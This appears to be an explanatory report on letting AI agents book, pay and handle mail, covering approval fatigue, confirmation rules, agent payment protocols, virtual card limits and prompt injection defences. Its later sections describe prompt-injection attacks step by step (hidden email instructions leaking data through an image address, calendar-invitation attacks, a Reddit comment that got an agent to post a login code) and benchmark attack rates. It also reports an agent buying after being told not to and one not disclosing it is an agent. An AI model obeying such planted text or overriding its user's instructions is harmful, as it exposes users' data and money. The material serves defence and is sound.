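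Whether a 17% miss rate is good depends on how often people catch dangerous commands themselves. For its August 2026 report, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code and replaced one permission prompt in each session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline known as approval fatigue.

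The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than someone whose own files were at risk. Anthropic also sells the product it was testing. Still, the gap is very large, and Yan's participants approved many unwanted actions in a session lasting only minutes. Anthropic accepts that automatic review may be worse for someone who reads every prompt carefully, and it recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

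On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that from the following week auto mode would be the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The error rates above come from coding, where a dangerous action such as deleting a database is easy to recognise. A hotel that doesn't suit the traveller is harder for a reviewing model to spot.

### What current assistants do

OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* and Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describe how two widely available agents handle purchases, messages and logins:

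| | ChatGPT's cloud browser | Gemini in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Asks in the chat before confirming a booking or making a payment | May ask the user to take over and complete the payment |
| Messages | Asks before actions that could be hard to reverse | Aims to ask before sending communications or scheduling events |
| Logins | User types the password into a secure form that the model can't see; the login lasts for later tasks | Asks permission to use Google's password manager, which doesn't share the password with the model |

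Gemini also asks the user to review a plan before it starts. Google warns that the agent might still buy something without permission, and both companies say only that the agent is designed to pause or aims to. A few checks don't depend on the model's judgement. For example, 9to5Google reports that Chrome requires confirmation before the agent opens any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks.

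For a connected app such as a calendar, OpenAI lets users choose whether ChatGPT always asks first, reads freely but asks before making changes, or approves low-risk actions automatically. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes an agent that stops before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. The user can then approve that one action or allow the same function for the rest of the session. Allowing it for the session is convenient when the agent is adding six calendar entries, but risky when it is sending emails.

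### How much people supervise in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates how often people are involved in agents' actions. The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers who build on Anthropic's models. They used Claude to judge, from each call and the instructions and conversation around it, whether a person appeared to be involved and whether the action could be undone.

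By this estimate, 73% of calls had some human involvement and 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The 73% is an upper limit because, in samples the researchers checked by hand, Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, but was nearly always right when it identified none. Involvement also doesn't mean that someone approved the action.

Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where an agent may read and edit files hundreds of times in one task. Such long tasks carry more weight in a sample of individual calls. A booking errand has fewer steps, but a larger share of them are consequential. If the conference trip takes 20 calls, including two non-refundable bookings and an email, 15% of the calls are irreversible. The low average should therefore give little reassurance to someone setting up a travel agent.

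The study also looked at records from Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That can work for code, because the user can test it and restore an earlier version, but interrupting an agent after it has bought a ticket doesn't help.

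### Predicting what the user would approve

Software could also learn which requests a particular person tends to approve. *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents* (Cui, Ding and Bi, 2026) proposes a system called PATH that predicts which permissions a person would grant, using facts such as their familiarity with AI and how much they value privacy. The product would then show them a batch of likely permissions to approve together.

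Some permissions depend on others. An agent can't place an order unless it may also add items to the basket and use the stored card. PATH estimates the probability that someone would allow the order if they had already allowed the other two actions, then multiplies it by the predicted probability that they would allow each of those actions. With made-up values of 0.8 for the order, 0.9 for the basket and 0.5 for the card, the result is 0.36. PATH therefore never predicts that someone would allow an order but refuse the card it requires.

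Cui and colleagues measured accuracy as the probability that the system ranks a randomly chosen permission someone granted above one they did not. Guessing would score 0.5. PATH scored 0.90 on simulated data but only 0.68 on real answers, about the same as the best rival method. The real answers came from 201 people, 51 of whom the researchers set aside for the test. These answers concerned sharing data, rather than buying things or sending messages.

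A score of 0.68 is too low to rely on, but the stronger objection is that even an accurate prediction is not consent, which a person gives to a particular action. Even if PATH correctly infers that people like the account holder usually let an agent spend money, that doesn't mean the account holder has agreed to this $380 ticket. Yan similarly distinguishes what a person generally prefers from what the task authorises.

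Past approvals are also unreliable evidence of what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software workers make these decisions, warns that repeated approvals may reflect "fatigue and delivery pressure, not preference". A system trained on such approvals would learn to allow actions that people accepted only because they were tired or under pressure to deliver. Preferences also change. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), the source of PATH's real data, 95.1% of participants chose "always share" at least once, but fewer gave permission when the agent made mistakes.

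The objection applies only partly to Cui and colleagues' proposal, because the user still approves the batch. A product could reasonably use predictions to order or group requests. The objection applies in full if the product acts on the predictions without the user's approval.

### A rule for when to ask

An account holder can decide which actions need a confirmation by comparing what it is likely to save with what it costs. The agent should ask when

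p × c × L > k

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, c is the chance that the person catches the error, L is the loss if they don't, and k is the cost of the interruption. Zhou and colleagues credit Horvitz with the earlier work on expected utility that applies this kind of reasoning to single decisions.

Suppose that 3% of an agent's bookings are wrong, the account holder catches 70% of the errors when asked to confirm, and a wrong booking costs $400. Asking then saves 0.03 × 0.7 × $400 = $8.40 per booking on average. If a wrong booking costs only $5, asking saves about 10 cents. Reading a detailed prompt took people about 33 seconds in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, which is worth about 28 cents at $30 an hour. Asking is therefore worthwhile when a wrong booking would cost more than about $13.

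The 70% is optimistic. With the 5% that Anthropic's testers managed after many prompts, a confirmation on the $400 booking reduces the expected loss by only 60 cents, from $12.00 to $11.40. That still exceeds 28 cents, so under the rule the agent should ask.

Each prompt can also make the others less effective, and the rule doesn't account for this if k includes only the time spent reading. Twenty confirmations for $5 actions together save about $2.10. If they tire the account holder enough to lower the catch rate on the $400 booking from 70% to 50%, they add $2.40 to the expected loss on that booking, besides the time spent reading them. People also sometimes refuse good requests, so an unnecessary prompt can stop the agent from doing something useful.

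With the same 3% and 70%, and rough guesses at the losses, the rule gives these results for the conference trip:

| Action | Possible loss | Expected saving | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for flights and hotels | Almost nothing | About $0 | No |
| Buy the flight | $380 | $7.98 | Yes |
| Reserve a non-refundable room | $420 | $8.82 | Yes |
| Reserve a room with free cancellation | $10 of effort | $0.21 | Not by the rule, but yes |
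| Add entries to the separate calendar | $2 of effort | $0.04 | No |
| Email the organiser | $5 of effort | About $0.10 | Not by the rule, but yes |

The agent should ask before booking the refundable room because it might have misread the terms. If the room is non-refundable, the loss is $420, and the confirmation gives the account holder a chance to catch the mistake. The agent can add the calendar entries without asking, as long as the traveller checks the departure time against the ticket, since a wrong entry could cause a missed flight.

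The rule fails for the email because money is a poor measure of the loss. A message that mentions a medical appointment, or goes to the wrong person, may embarrass the account holder or harm someone else, and compensation can't make the information private again. Any price put on this loss would be a guess. It is simpler to require the agent to ask for confirmation before it sends any message to another person, reveals private information, or does anything that affects someone who hasn't agreed to it.

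The rule also works badly when nobody can estimate p. A 3% error rate might describe an agent's ordinary mistakes, but someone who plants instructions in a hotel listing can make an error far more likely on the action that benefits them. Because the rule applies to one action at a time, it can also miss losses that add up. An agent that adds a $12 extra to each purchase always stays below the $13 threshold, so the confirmation for a larger purchase should also show the running total.

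## Letting the agent pay

Account holders sometimes approve a bad purchase, and an agent may buy something without asking. The payment method can limit the loss in both cases, because a bank or payment company can refuse a charge whatever the model outputs. How much it can refuse depends on which payment method the account holder gave the agent.

### Ways to pay compared

| Payment method | Who sees the card number | Spending limit, and who enforces it | Reversing the payment |
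|---|---|---|---|
| Card saved with the shop | The shop or its payment processor; the agent usually sees only the last four digits | The card's ordinary limit, enforced by the bank | Refund from the shop, or a dispute through the bank |
| Card details typed by the agent | The agent's software, the shop and possibly the model | The card's ordinary limit, enforced by the bank | The same routes, though a dispute may be harder to win |
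| Virtual or single-use card | The agent and the shop see only a substitute number | Amount, expiry date and sometimes shop, enforced by the card issuer | As for an ordinary card |
| Token limited by shop and amount | The company that stores the card; the shop receives the token | Shop, amount and expiry, enforced by the company that issued the token | As for an ordinary card |
| Digital wallet with a card behind it | The wallet provider or the bank; the shop usually receives a token | The wallet's and the bank's own rules, often with approval on the phone | Usually as for an ordinary card |
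| Cryptocurrency transfer | There is no card number; anyone with the wallet's key can spend | The balance, or rules in the wallet software | Only if the recipient sends the money back |

A saved card keeps the card number from the agent, but a logged-in agent can still order anything the shop sells. In an example from Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), a person asks an agent for a shirt under $30 and tells it not to buy one, but it orders one anyway. The shop accepts the order because the agent has a valid access token from weeks earlier that permits checkout, and the instruction not to buy never left the company that runs the agent.

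Typing in the card details is riskier, because anyone who copies them can use them at other shops until the bank replaces the card. An agent may also offer to do this unprompted. Yang reports in *Why Shopping Agents Are a Security and Payments Headache* that when the venture capitalist Yuechen Zhao asked an agent called Instinct to look up hotels on Booking.com, it offered to fill out the booking form.

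Some banks and card companies let customers create a virtual card, which is a substitute card number with its own spending limit and expiry date. It works on most sites that take cards, so it is the easiest safeguard to add when an agent books through a browser. The account holder should check whether the limit applies to each payment or to the total. With a limit of $400 per payment, an agent could buy the same $380 ticket twice.

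Cryptocurrency is a poor choice for an unattended agent because no bank can reverse a mistaken transfer. Many of the payment tools that the UK AI Security Institute counted handle cryptocurrency, and anyone who installs one of these should keep only a small balance in its wallet.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

A payment mandate is a digitally signed record of what an agent was authorised to buy and on what terms. A virtual card can limit an agent to $400, but it contains no record of what the account holder wanted to buy. Other companies can use the mandate's signature to verify who signed it and whether anyone has changed it since.

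Google introduced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. Its overview describes AP2 as an open extension to MCP and two other standards, one for messages between agents and one for shopping. Slides from Google, published by the payments company Worldline, show three kinds of mandate. A cart mandate covers a purchase the account holder approves in person, and an intent mandate covers one the agent makes while they are away. The third, the payment mandate, goes to the card network and the banks.

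In Google's original design, a purchase with the account holder present goes roughly like this, using the flight as the example:

1. The agent finds a return ticket for $380.
2. The airline prepares a cart with the exact flights, price and terms, and signs it. This commits the airline to the offer.
3. The account holder reads the cart on a trusted screen, outside the agent's control, and signs it with a key stored on their phone.
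4. A credentials provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies a payment token. The agent doesn't need the card number.
5. The bank and the card network receive the Payment Mandate, which indicates that an agent took part and that the account holder was present.
6. The bank approves the charge, refuses it or asks the account holder for a further check, such as a login code.

Step 3 is a confirmation of the kind described in the previous section, but its details come from the airline's signed cart, so the agent can't misreport the price or the date.

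When the account holder is absent, they have to sign before anyone knows exactly what the agent will buy:

1. The account holder asks for a Wednesday evening flight if the price falls below $350. The agent restates the request, including conditions and an expiry date.
2. The account holder checks this version and signs it as an intent mandate.
3. The agent watches prices. When it finds a match, the airline prepares and signs a cart.
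4. If the airline is unsure that the cart fits the request, it can require the account holder to come back and confirm.
5. Otherwise the agent buys the ticket on the authority of the intent mandate, and the Payment Mandate marks the account holder as absent.

The difficult part is turning a request into conditions that software can check. In the data format Google published at launch, an intent mandate had separate fields for permitted merchants, particular products, refundability and expiry, but the rest of the request could be written in ordinary language. A program can easily compare a shop's name with a list, but to check the departure date it may have to interpret a sentence, which it could get wrong. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), from Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, raises the related legal problem that the law sets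 fixed requirements for payments while AI systems behave unpredictably.

The Fortune article recommends that the user approve a structured version of the task before the agent starts. For the shirt, this would limit the agent to 15 minutes of searching and forbid it from buying anything or giving another agent authority to buy. Each company involved would check these limits before acting. AP2's records would also help in a dispute because they can show what information each participant received.

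A mandate restricts only purchases made through the protocol. If the agent is also logged in to a shop account with a saved card, it can check out there without a mandate. A user who wants mandates to limit the agent has to remove its other ways to pay.

### OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol, also in September 2025, together with Instant Checkout, a feature for buying products inside ChatGPT. The protocol limits the charge itself. If the hotel in the conference trip supported it, the payment would work like this:

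1. The agent sends the hotel the dates and the guest's details. The hotel returns a checkout with the room, taxes and total price, $420.
2. The account holder reviews the total and chooses a stored card.
3. The agent's platform asks the hotel's payment processor for a token. The request specifies the hotel, this particular checkout, a maximum of $420 and an expiry time.
4. The processor issues the token, and the platform passes it to the hotel.
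5. The hotel charges the token through the processor, which refuses any charge outside those limits.

The hotel never receives the card number, and a thief who stole the token couldn't use it with another seller. Since the hotel remains the seller, it handles cancellations and refunds as usual.

The token is more restricted than most virtual cards because it is valid for a single checkout. But its limits apply only to the charge, so the processor has no reason to refuse a room booking for the wrong week if the price is within the limit. An AP2 intent mandate can record more of what the account holder wanted, although someone then has to check the purchase against it.

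Trusted Agents' *The Agentic Shift* reports that OpenAI has since stepped back from handling transactions itself and now sends ChatGPT users' purchases through other companies' apps. The protocol doesn't depend on Instant Checkout, and other agents and shops can still use it. But ChatGPT users' protection now depends on the app that takes the payment, so they may want to check whether it uses a limited token or a saved card.

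### What Visa and Mastercard add

A shop cannot tell from a virtual card or a limited token whether an agent is legitimate. Visa's *Security and Trust* explains that a shop should block malicious bots, but loses a sale if it blocks an agent acting for a real customer.

Visa has a directory of verified agents and a Trusted Agent Protocol, which agents use to sign their requests to a shop. Mastercard's Agent Pay accepts payments only from registered agents and replaces the card number with a network token. Birch (2026) notes in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* that these measures show that an agent is registered with a card network. On their own, they don't give a shop legally recognised proof of whom the agent acts for or what that person authorised.

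Mastercard and Google have tried to close part of this gap with Verifiable Intent, a system meant to link an agent's actions to the consumer's explicit authorisation. The card networks are also working with Ant International, a payments company, on a common way to identify agents, called "know your agent". According to Electronic Payments International, the framework would set shared principles for registering agents, but each company would still make its own checks, so Visa might accept an agent that Mastercard rejects.

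The programmes now handle real payments in Europe. Birch reports that Visa announced live agent transactions there in July 2026, with more than 30 card issuers and merchants including the travel site lastminute.com. Mastercard says all its European issuers can now handle Agent Pay, though their customers may not be using it. It has also completed Denmark's first payment by an agent, with Danske Bank.

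| System | What it adds to the payment | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Payments Protocol | Signed records of what the account holder approved | Open protocol; works only if the agent, shop and payment provider all support it |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | A token limited to one shop, amount and checkout | Open protocol; OpenAI has stepped back from its own checkout |
| Visa's agent programme | Signed requests and a directory of verified agents | Live transactions in Europe |
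| Mastercard Agent Pay | Registered agents and network tokens | All European issuers enabled, according to Mastercard |

Other payment companies are also working on agent payments. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* lists an American Express programme from April 2026 that includes purchase protection for agent transactions, and a Stripe protocol for payments by autonomous software. American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* covers a Mastercard product for very small, very frequent payments between agents. In the same article, the consultant Richard Crone complains that Visa is equipping the language models before equipping its own banks and retailers.

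People do buy things with agents that don't depend on these systems. Birch reports that shopping was the most common use of Meta's Muse, according to the company, with purchases averaging more than $200. That suggests people are more willing to pay through an agent than the 2025 Comet data indicated, at least if they chose to install one. Mastercard's *The race for intent, consent & control* reports that only one in ten people in the general public are willing to let an agent complete a purchase on its own.

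### The six banks' warning

On 22 September 2026, Bank of America, Capital One, ING, NatWest, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank published a paper, *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*. The banks wrote that they wanted to enable agent purchases and that customers were enthusiastic, but that the technology was moving faster than industry standards and consumer protection.

The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026) quotes a statement by international banks that "Consumers are unclear if AI will act in their interests". The banks added that customers worry an agent will buy the wrong thing, overspend or lose their money to a scam, and don't know who would help them if it did. They also objected to agents that ask for card details and type them directly into websites, and to agents that might steer people towards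 payment methods with weaker protection.

*Крупные банки опасаются, что агенты искусственного интеллекта могут повысить риск мошенничества* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a Russian-language account, describes further risks. Criminals could take over or impersonate agents and shops, and shops could face large numbers of payment disputes. It is also unclear who is responsible when an agent exceeds its authority.

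The paper sets out principles under five headings: transparency, security, privacy, consumer choice and compatibility between systems. The first principle is that everyone involved should be "aware when an AI agent is helping to make or facilitate a transaction" and know whom it is acting for (quoted in full in Loosemore's *Does Meta's Muse AI Agent try to pretend it's human?*, 2026). The banks also want AI companies to follow the standards that apply to payment processing. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that they want an auditable record of what the customer asked for, what authority they granted and what happened before and after payment. The banks plan to take their proposals to policymakers.

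These requests mostly address the weaknesses of the payment methods above. For example, a bank that receives a charge for a $380 ticket can't tell whether the customer asked for that ticket, and the proposed record would let it check. The banks also have a commercial interest, since they issue cards and lose business when agents steer customers to other ways of paying. Typing card numbers into websites is risky regardless of that interest.

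Payment companies were already building some of what the banks requested. Five days before the paper appeared, Adams (2026) reported in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* that Visa and Mastercard had released products to manage the risks of agents. Pizzolato (2026) observed in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* that the banks were calling for standards while other companies were going ahead with the technology.

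Mastercard's public position differs from the banks' in emphasis. Its chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, argues in PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026) that people will gain confidence in agents by using them, and he expects people to start with limited purchasing authority. He was discussing agents generally, not answering the banks. The two views are compatible if early purchases are small and the limits work. But a run of successful purchases is weak evidence that an agent is safe, because failures may be rare but expensive.

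The first principle conflicts with how Muse, a popular agent, behaves. Loosemore asked a friend to have Muse look up rubbish collection dates on a website Loosemore had built. The site also offered a programming interface and an MCP server, but Muse used the ordinary web pages and didn't identify itself as an agent. This was a single informal test, but Amazon made the same complaint when it blocked Muse.

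The problem of missing information was still unsolved in November. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) describes panellists at a banking conference discussing how a bank could verify what a shopper had delegated. Michelle's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) reports that some US banks have warned customers that they could have to pay for an agent's mistakes.

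### Payment limits for the conference trip

The agent books the trip through guest checkout, so virtual cards are the most practical choice. Suppose the account holder has approved the $380 flight and the $420 hotel room, and creates a separate card for each:

| | Flight card | Hotel card |
|---|---|---|
| Total limit | $380 | $450, to cover a local tax of up to $30 |
| Permitted merchant | The airline | The hotel |
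| Expiry | End of the booking day | The day after checkout |

The two limits add up to $830, so the agent can't exceed the $900 budget even though neither card's issuer knows about the other card. This works only if the limits add up to no more than the budget. With a $500 limit on each card, the agent could buy a $480 flight and a $490 hotel stay, for a total of $970.

Limits set before the search are less convenient. If the account holder allows $450 each for the flight and the room, the issuer will refuse a $470 flight even if a $300 room would keep the total to $770. The agent should then ask the account holder to divide the budget differently. A single card with a $900 limit would avoid the refusal but would also let the agent spend $700 on the flight.

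The hotel card needs a later expiry date because many hotels take payment on arrival. Some also place a temporary hold for extras or ask to see the card at the desk, and a single-use number won't work for either. The account holder should check the hotel's card rules before booking and may need to show an ordinary card at check-in.

The merchant limit is meant to stop payments to fake shops. The Green Sheet reports that the scam-detection service Ask Silver found fraudulent sites impersonating British retailers in ChatGPT's shopping results. The Green Sheet also notes that the payment industry has put much more work into verifying agents than into verifying sellers. The account holder should therefore choose the permitted merchants personally. Some virtual cards instead lock to the first shop that charges them, which gives no protection if that shop is fake.

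With these cards, some errors fail at the payment stage and others go through:

| Agent's error | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses a $520 flight | Stopped | Above the flight limit |
| Books the conference hotel for $580 | Stopped | Above the hotel limit, and the wrong merchant |
| Buys the $380 ticket twice | Second purchase stopped | The limit applies to the total |
| Pays a fake airline site | Stopped | The merchant is not permitted |
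| Adds $15 for a seat on the plane | Stopped | The flight limit has no margin |
| Adds a $25 breakfast at the hotel | Goes through | It fits within the $30 margin |
| Books a non-refundable room instead of a refundable one | Goes through | The issuer doesn't check cancellation terms |
| Misspells the traveller's name | Goes through | The charge is correct |
| Books the following Wednesday for $380 | Goes through | The price and merchant are correct |

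A tighter limit won't prevent a booking for the wrong date, because the card issuer normally checks the merchant and amount, not whether the travel date matches the request. With AP2, the date would appear in the airline's signed cart, where the account holder could spot the mistake before paying. With a virtual card, the best remaining chance to spot it is in the airline's confirmation, which the account holder should read on the day of booking, while this ticket's free 24-hour cancellation still applies.

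## Protecting the agent from hostile messages and web pages

Spending limits cap how much money an agent can lose on a purchase, but they don't protect the mailbox or the calendar. Anyone who can write something the agent reads can try to manipulate it. That includes anyone who knows the account holder's email address or can send them a calendar invitation, and any seller or customer who writes on a product page.

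### Why the model can't separate data from instructions

When an agent reads an email, the software adds it to the same text as the account holder's request. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes prompt injection to this arrangement, because language models operate directly on text and have no formal way to distinguish instructions from data.

Database software solved a similar problem by sending commands and values separately, so that a customer's name can't run as a command. A language model receives instructions and data together as text. Developers mark which parts of the text come from the user and which come from a tool, and they train the model to give tool results less authority. But the model learns to do this from examples, and the software doesn't enforce it.

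Training a model to ignore every instruction in untrusted content wouldn't work either, because a useful agent has to follow some of them. A conference organiser may write "Please reply with your arrival time", or a hotel page may ask guests to enter their names as they appear on their passports. These requests differ from an attack only in whether the account holder would want the agent to act on them, which can't be determined from the text alone. Surapani and colleagues therefore argue that a check on an action should cover the source of the content that prompted it as well as the agent's permissions.

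Agents normally mix trusted and untrusted text. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined OpenClaw and three similar agents that people run on their own computers. All four put trusted and untrusted data into one shared text, whereas an operating system keeps each program's memory separate. The agents' setup files contain security advice for the model, but Pirch and colleagues point out that later text can override this advice because nothing outside the model enforces it.

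### The dangerous combination

Prompt injection does the most damage when an agent has private data, reads untrusted content, and can send data out or change something. The software developer Simon Willison called a close version of this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025.

An agent without an email tool can still leak information by opening a web address, because the address can contain private text and the site's owner can see every address visitors request. Loading an image from the web can leak information in the same way.

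| Task | Untrusted content | Private data | Sending or changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare products in a logged-out browser | Product pages, reviews | Only what the request contains | Opens web pages |
| Summarise the inbox | Messages | The mailbox | None, if the assistant can't open links or load images |
| Answer email | Messages | The mailbox | Sends messages |
| Schedule a meeting | Invitations, replies | The calendar | Creates events, sends invitations |
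| Shop in a logged-in account | Product pages, reviews | Home address, past orders | Places orders |
| Book a hotel through guest checkout | The hotel's pages | Name, contact details, card number | Makes a reservation |
| Add events the account holder typed in | None | The calendar, if the agent can read it | Creates events |

Answering email, scheduling, shopping and booking all involve the full combination, and companies use these tasks to advertise agents. An inbox holds both the private data and the untrusted content, so an agent can't read one without the other.

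### Three attacks that worked

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security described EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. The attacker only had to send an email, which the recipient didn't need to open. When the recipient later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieved the email along with other documents. Instructions hidden in the email made Copilot put internal information into the address of an image, and loading the image sent that information to the attacker. The email also got past Microsoft's filter for detecting prompt injections. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

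*Invitation Is All You Need* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes attacks on Google's Gemini assistant through calendar invitations. The researchers put instructions in an invitation, and Gemini read them when the user asked about upcoming events. They got Gemini to delete events and, in a home with connected devices, to open the shutters and turn on the boiler. Before the paper's publication, Google added several defences, including more confirmations for sensitive actions.

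In August 2025, researchers at the browser company Brave reported an attack they had tested on Perplexity's Comet. They hid instructions in a Reddit comment and then asked Comet to summarise the page. The agent looked up the user's email address on their Perplexity account page, requested a login code, read the code in the user's logged-in mailbox, and posted the address and code in a reply to the comment. Anyone who saw the reply in time could have taken over the Perplexity account.

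Perplexity changed Comet within days. Brave found the first fix incomplete and, after publishing its findings, reported that a second fix hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack. Brave makes a competing browser, but it described the steps in enough detail for others to check them.

In each case the user had asked for something harmless, such as a summary, so a careful request would have offered no protection.

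### AgentDojo

To measure how often such attacks succeed, researchers need an environment where they can safely plant hostile text. AgentDojo simulates four: a travel agency, a bank, the messaging service Slack, and an office workspace with email, a calendar and file storage. Debenedetti and colleagues filled each with invented data and wrote a set of ordinary user tasks and a set of attacker goals. They paired every task with every goal in the same environment, which gave 629 test cases.

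| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Test cases | Example of a user's task | Example of an attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 | Count today's appointments | Obtain a security code by email |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | Reserve the cheapest top-rated hotel in London | Reserve the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | Pay a bill stored in a file | Receive as much money as possible |
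| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | Invite a colleague whose address is on her website | Send someone a phishing link |

The attacker's text goes into places that a stranger could realistically control and that the agent will read during the task. A program then compares the environment before and after the run to see whether the agent made the right reservation or sent the money. Some other benchmarks use a language model as the judge, but an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

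AgentDojo reports three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task without doing anything the attacker wanted. The targeted attack success rate is the share in which the attacker achieves their goal. Evaluating a defence requires all three, because an agent that refuses to read email would have a perfect security score but be useless as an assistant.

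In 2024 the best agents completed fewer than 66% of the tasks when not under attack, and attacks on them succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases. More capable models were often easier to attack, perhaps because weaker ones failed to carry out the attacker's instructions even when they tried.

Current models do far better, and old benchmarks no longer distinguish the strongest ones. Anthropic's July safety report for Claude Opus 5, *System Card* (2026), notes that Claude models have reached the limit of most public injection tests. Newer benchmarks are also meant to be more realistic. AgentDyn, which *StepGuard* (2026) uses to evaluate a filter, has longer shopping and daily-life tasks and includes helpful instructions from third parties, so a defence that discards every instruction it finds would fail some of the tasks.

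### Attack success rates in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives the most detailed recent figures. They come from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several AI developers. Gray Swan held public competitions in which people tried to hijack leading models, then selected 1,804 attacks that worked on more than one model. The benchmark's 37 scenarios involve serious harm, such as leaking private data or making unintended payments.

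| Model | Attack succeeds within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from a company other than Anthropic, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic chose which results to publish. Anthropic left out models that had been targets in the competitions, because attackers had tailored their attacks to those models. The Claude models ran without filters made specifically to block prompt injection, while other companies' models may have had such filters.

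Attackers given 15 attempts hijacked Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases when it operated a computer through the screen, but in none when it used ordinary tools. This suggests that agents are harder to hijack when they use connectors than when they use a browser, although the tasks also differed.

The rates also depend on which attacks the test includes. In July, Anthropic reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 within 15 attempts on a smaller version of the benchmark, compared with 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By September, the benchmark had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the rate for Opus 5 had risen to 4.8%. Anthropic had also changed part of the set-up, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

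Anthropic built 110 test environments for browser agents and attempted ten attacks in each. Without safeguards, 2.64% of the attacks against Fable 5.1 succeeded, while none succeeded with auto mode on.

Zero successes in 110 environments is good evidence, but a true failure rate of up to about 2.7% of environments could also produce that result by chance. Also, red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) had developed the attacks against the older Claude Opus 4.7, so the test didn't measure what they could do by working directly against Fable 5.1 with auto mode on. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

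Models have become much better at resisting attacks within a year. VentureBeat reported that in February a single attack against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through the screen without safeguards. In September, the figure for Fable 5.1 in a similar test was 0.07%.

### Why repeated attempts succeed more often

A low rate for one attempt can still become a high rate for a persistent attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

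1 − (1 − p)^k

For Opus 5 in September, p was 0.4%, so the formula gives 5.8% for 15 attempts, which is close to the measured 4.8%. For GPT-5.6 Sol in July, p was 3.1%, and the formula gives 38%, almost double the measured 20.0%.

The formula overestimates because attempts on the same scenario aren't independent. A model may resist every attack in one scenario and fail repeatedly in another. For example, Opus 5 failed in 5 of 2,800 attempts when it operated a computer, and all five failures were in the same scenario out of 14. System cards therefore often report both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. In February, according to VentureBeat, 200 attempts raised the success rate against Opus 4.6 from 17.8% to 78.6%. Safeguards reduced the 78.6% rate only to 57.1%.

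Which success rate matters depends on the attacker. Someone who doesn't care whose agent they compromise can send one hostile email to each of a million people with agents, and at a rate of 0.1%, about 1,000 of those attacks will succeed. Someone who wants a particular person's mailbox will keep trying, so the rate over many attempts matters. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know exactly which system they face and that repeated attempts are easier to detect. But a stranger can easily send several differently worded messages to the same mailbox.

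### Training and filters

Developers train models on examples of injection to carry on with the user's task, and they also add filters. Anthropic's probes inspect the result of each tool call and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. Auto mode also reviews each proposed action, so an attack has to get past both checks. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes how Microsoft combines a filter called Prompt Shields with spotlighting, which marks untrusted text to help the model recognise it.

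Some filters help much more than others. In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, an attacker that adapted its approach succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5. The original safeguards reduced this to 7.6%, and improved ones reduced it to 1.4%.

When filters raise false alarms, agents complete fewer tasks. In the AgentDojo study, a separate detector reduced successful attacks to 8%, but it blocked so much harmless content that the agent finished far fewer tasks. Newer checks are more selective. In Anthropic's test, auto mode seldom raised false alarms during coding work, but the test didn't include bookings or email.

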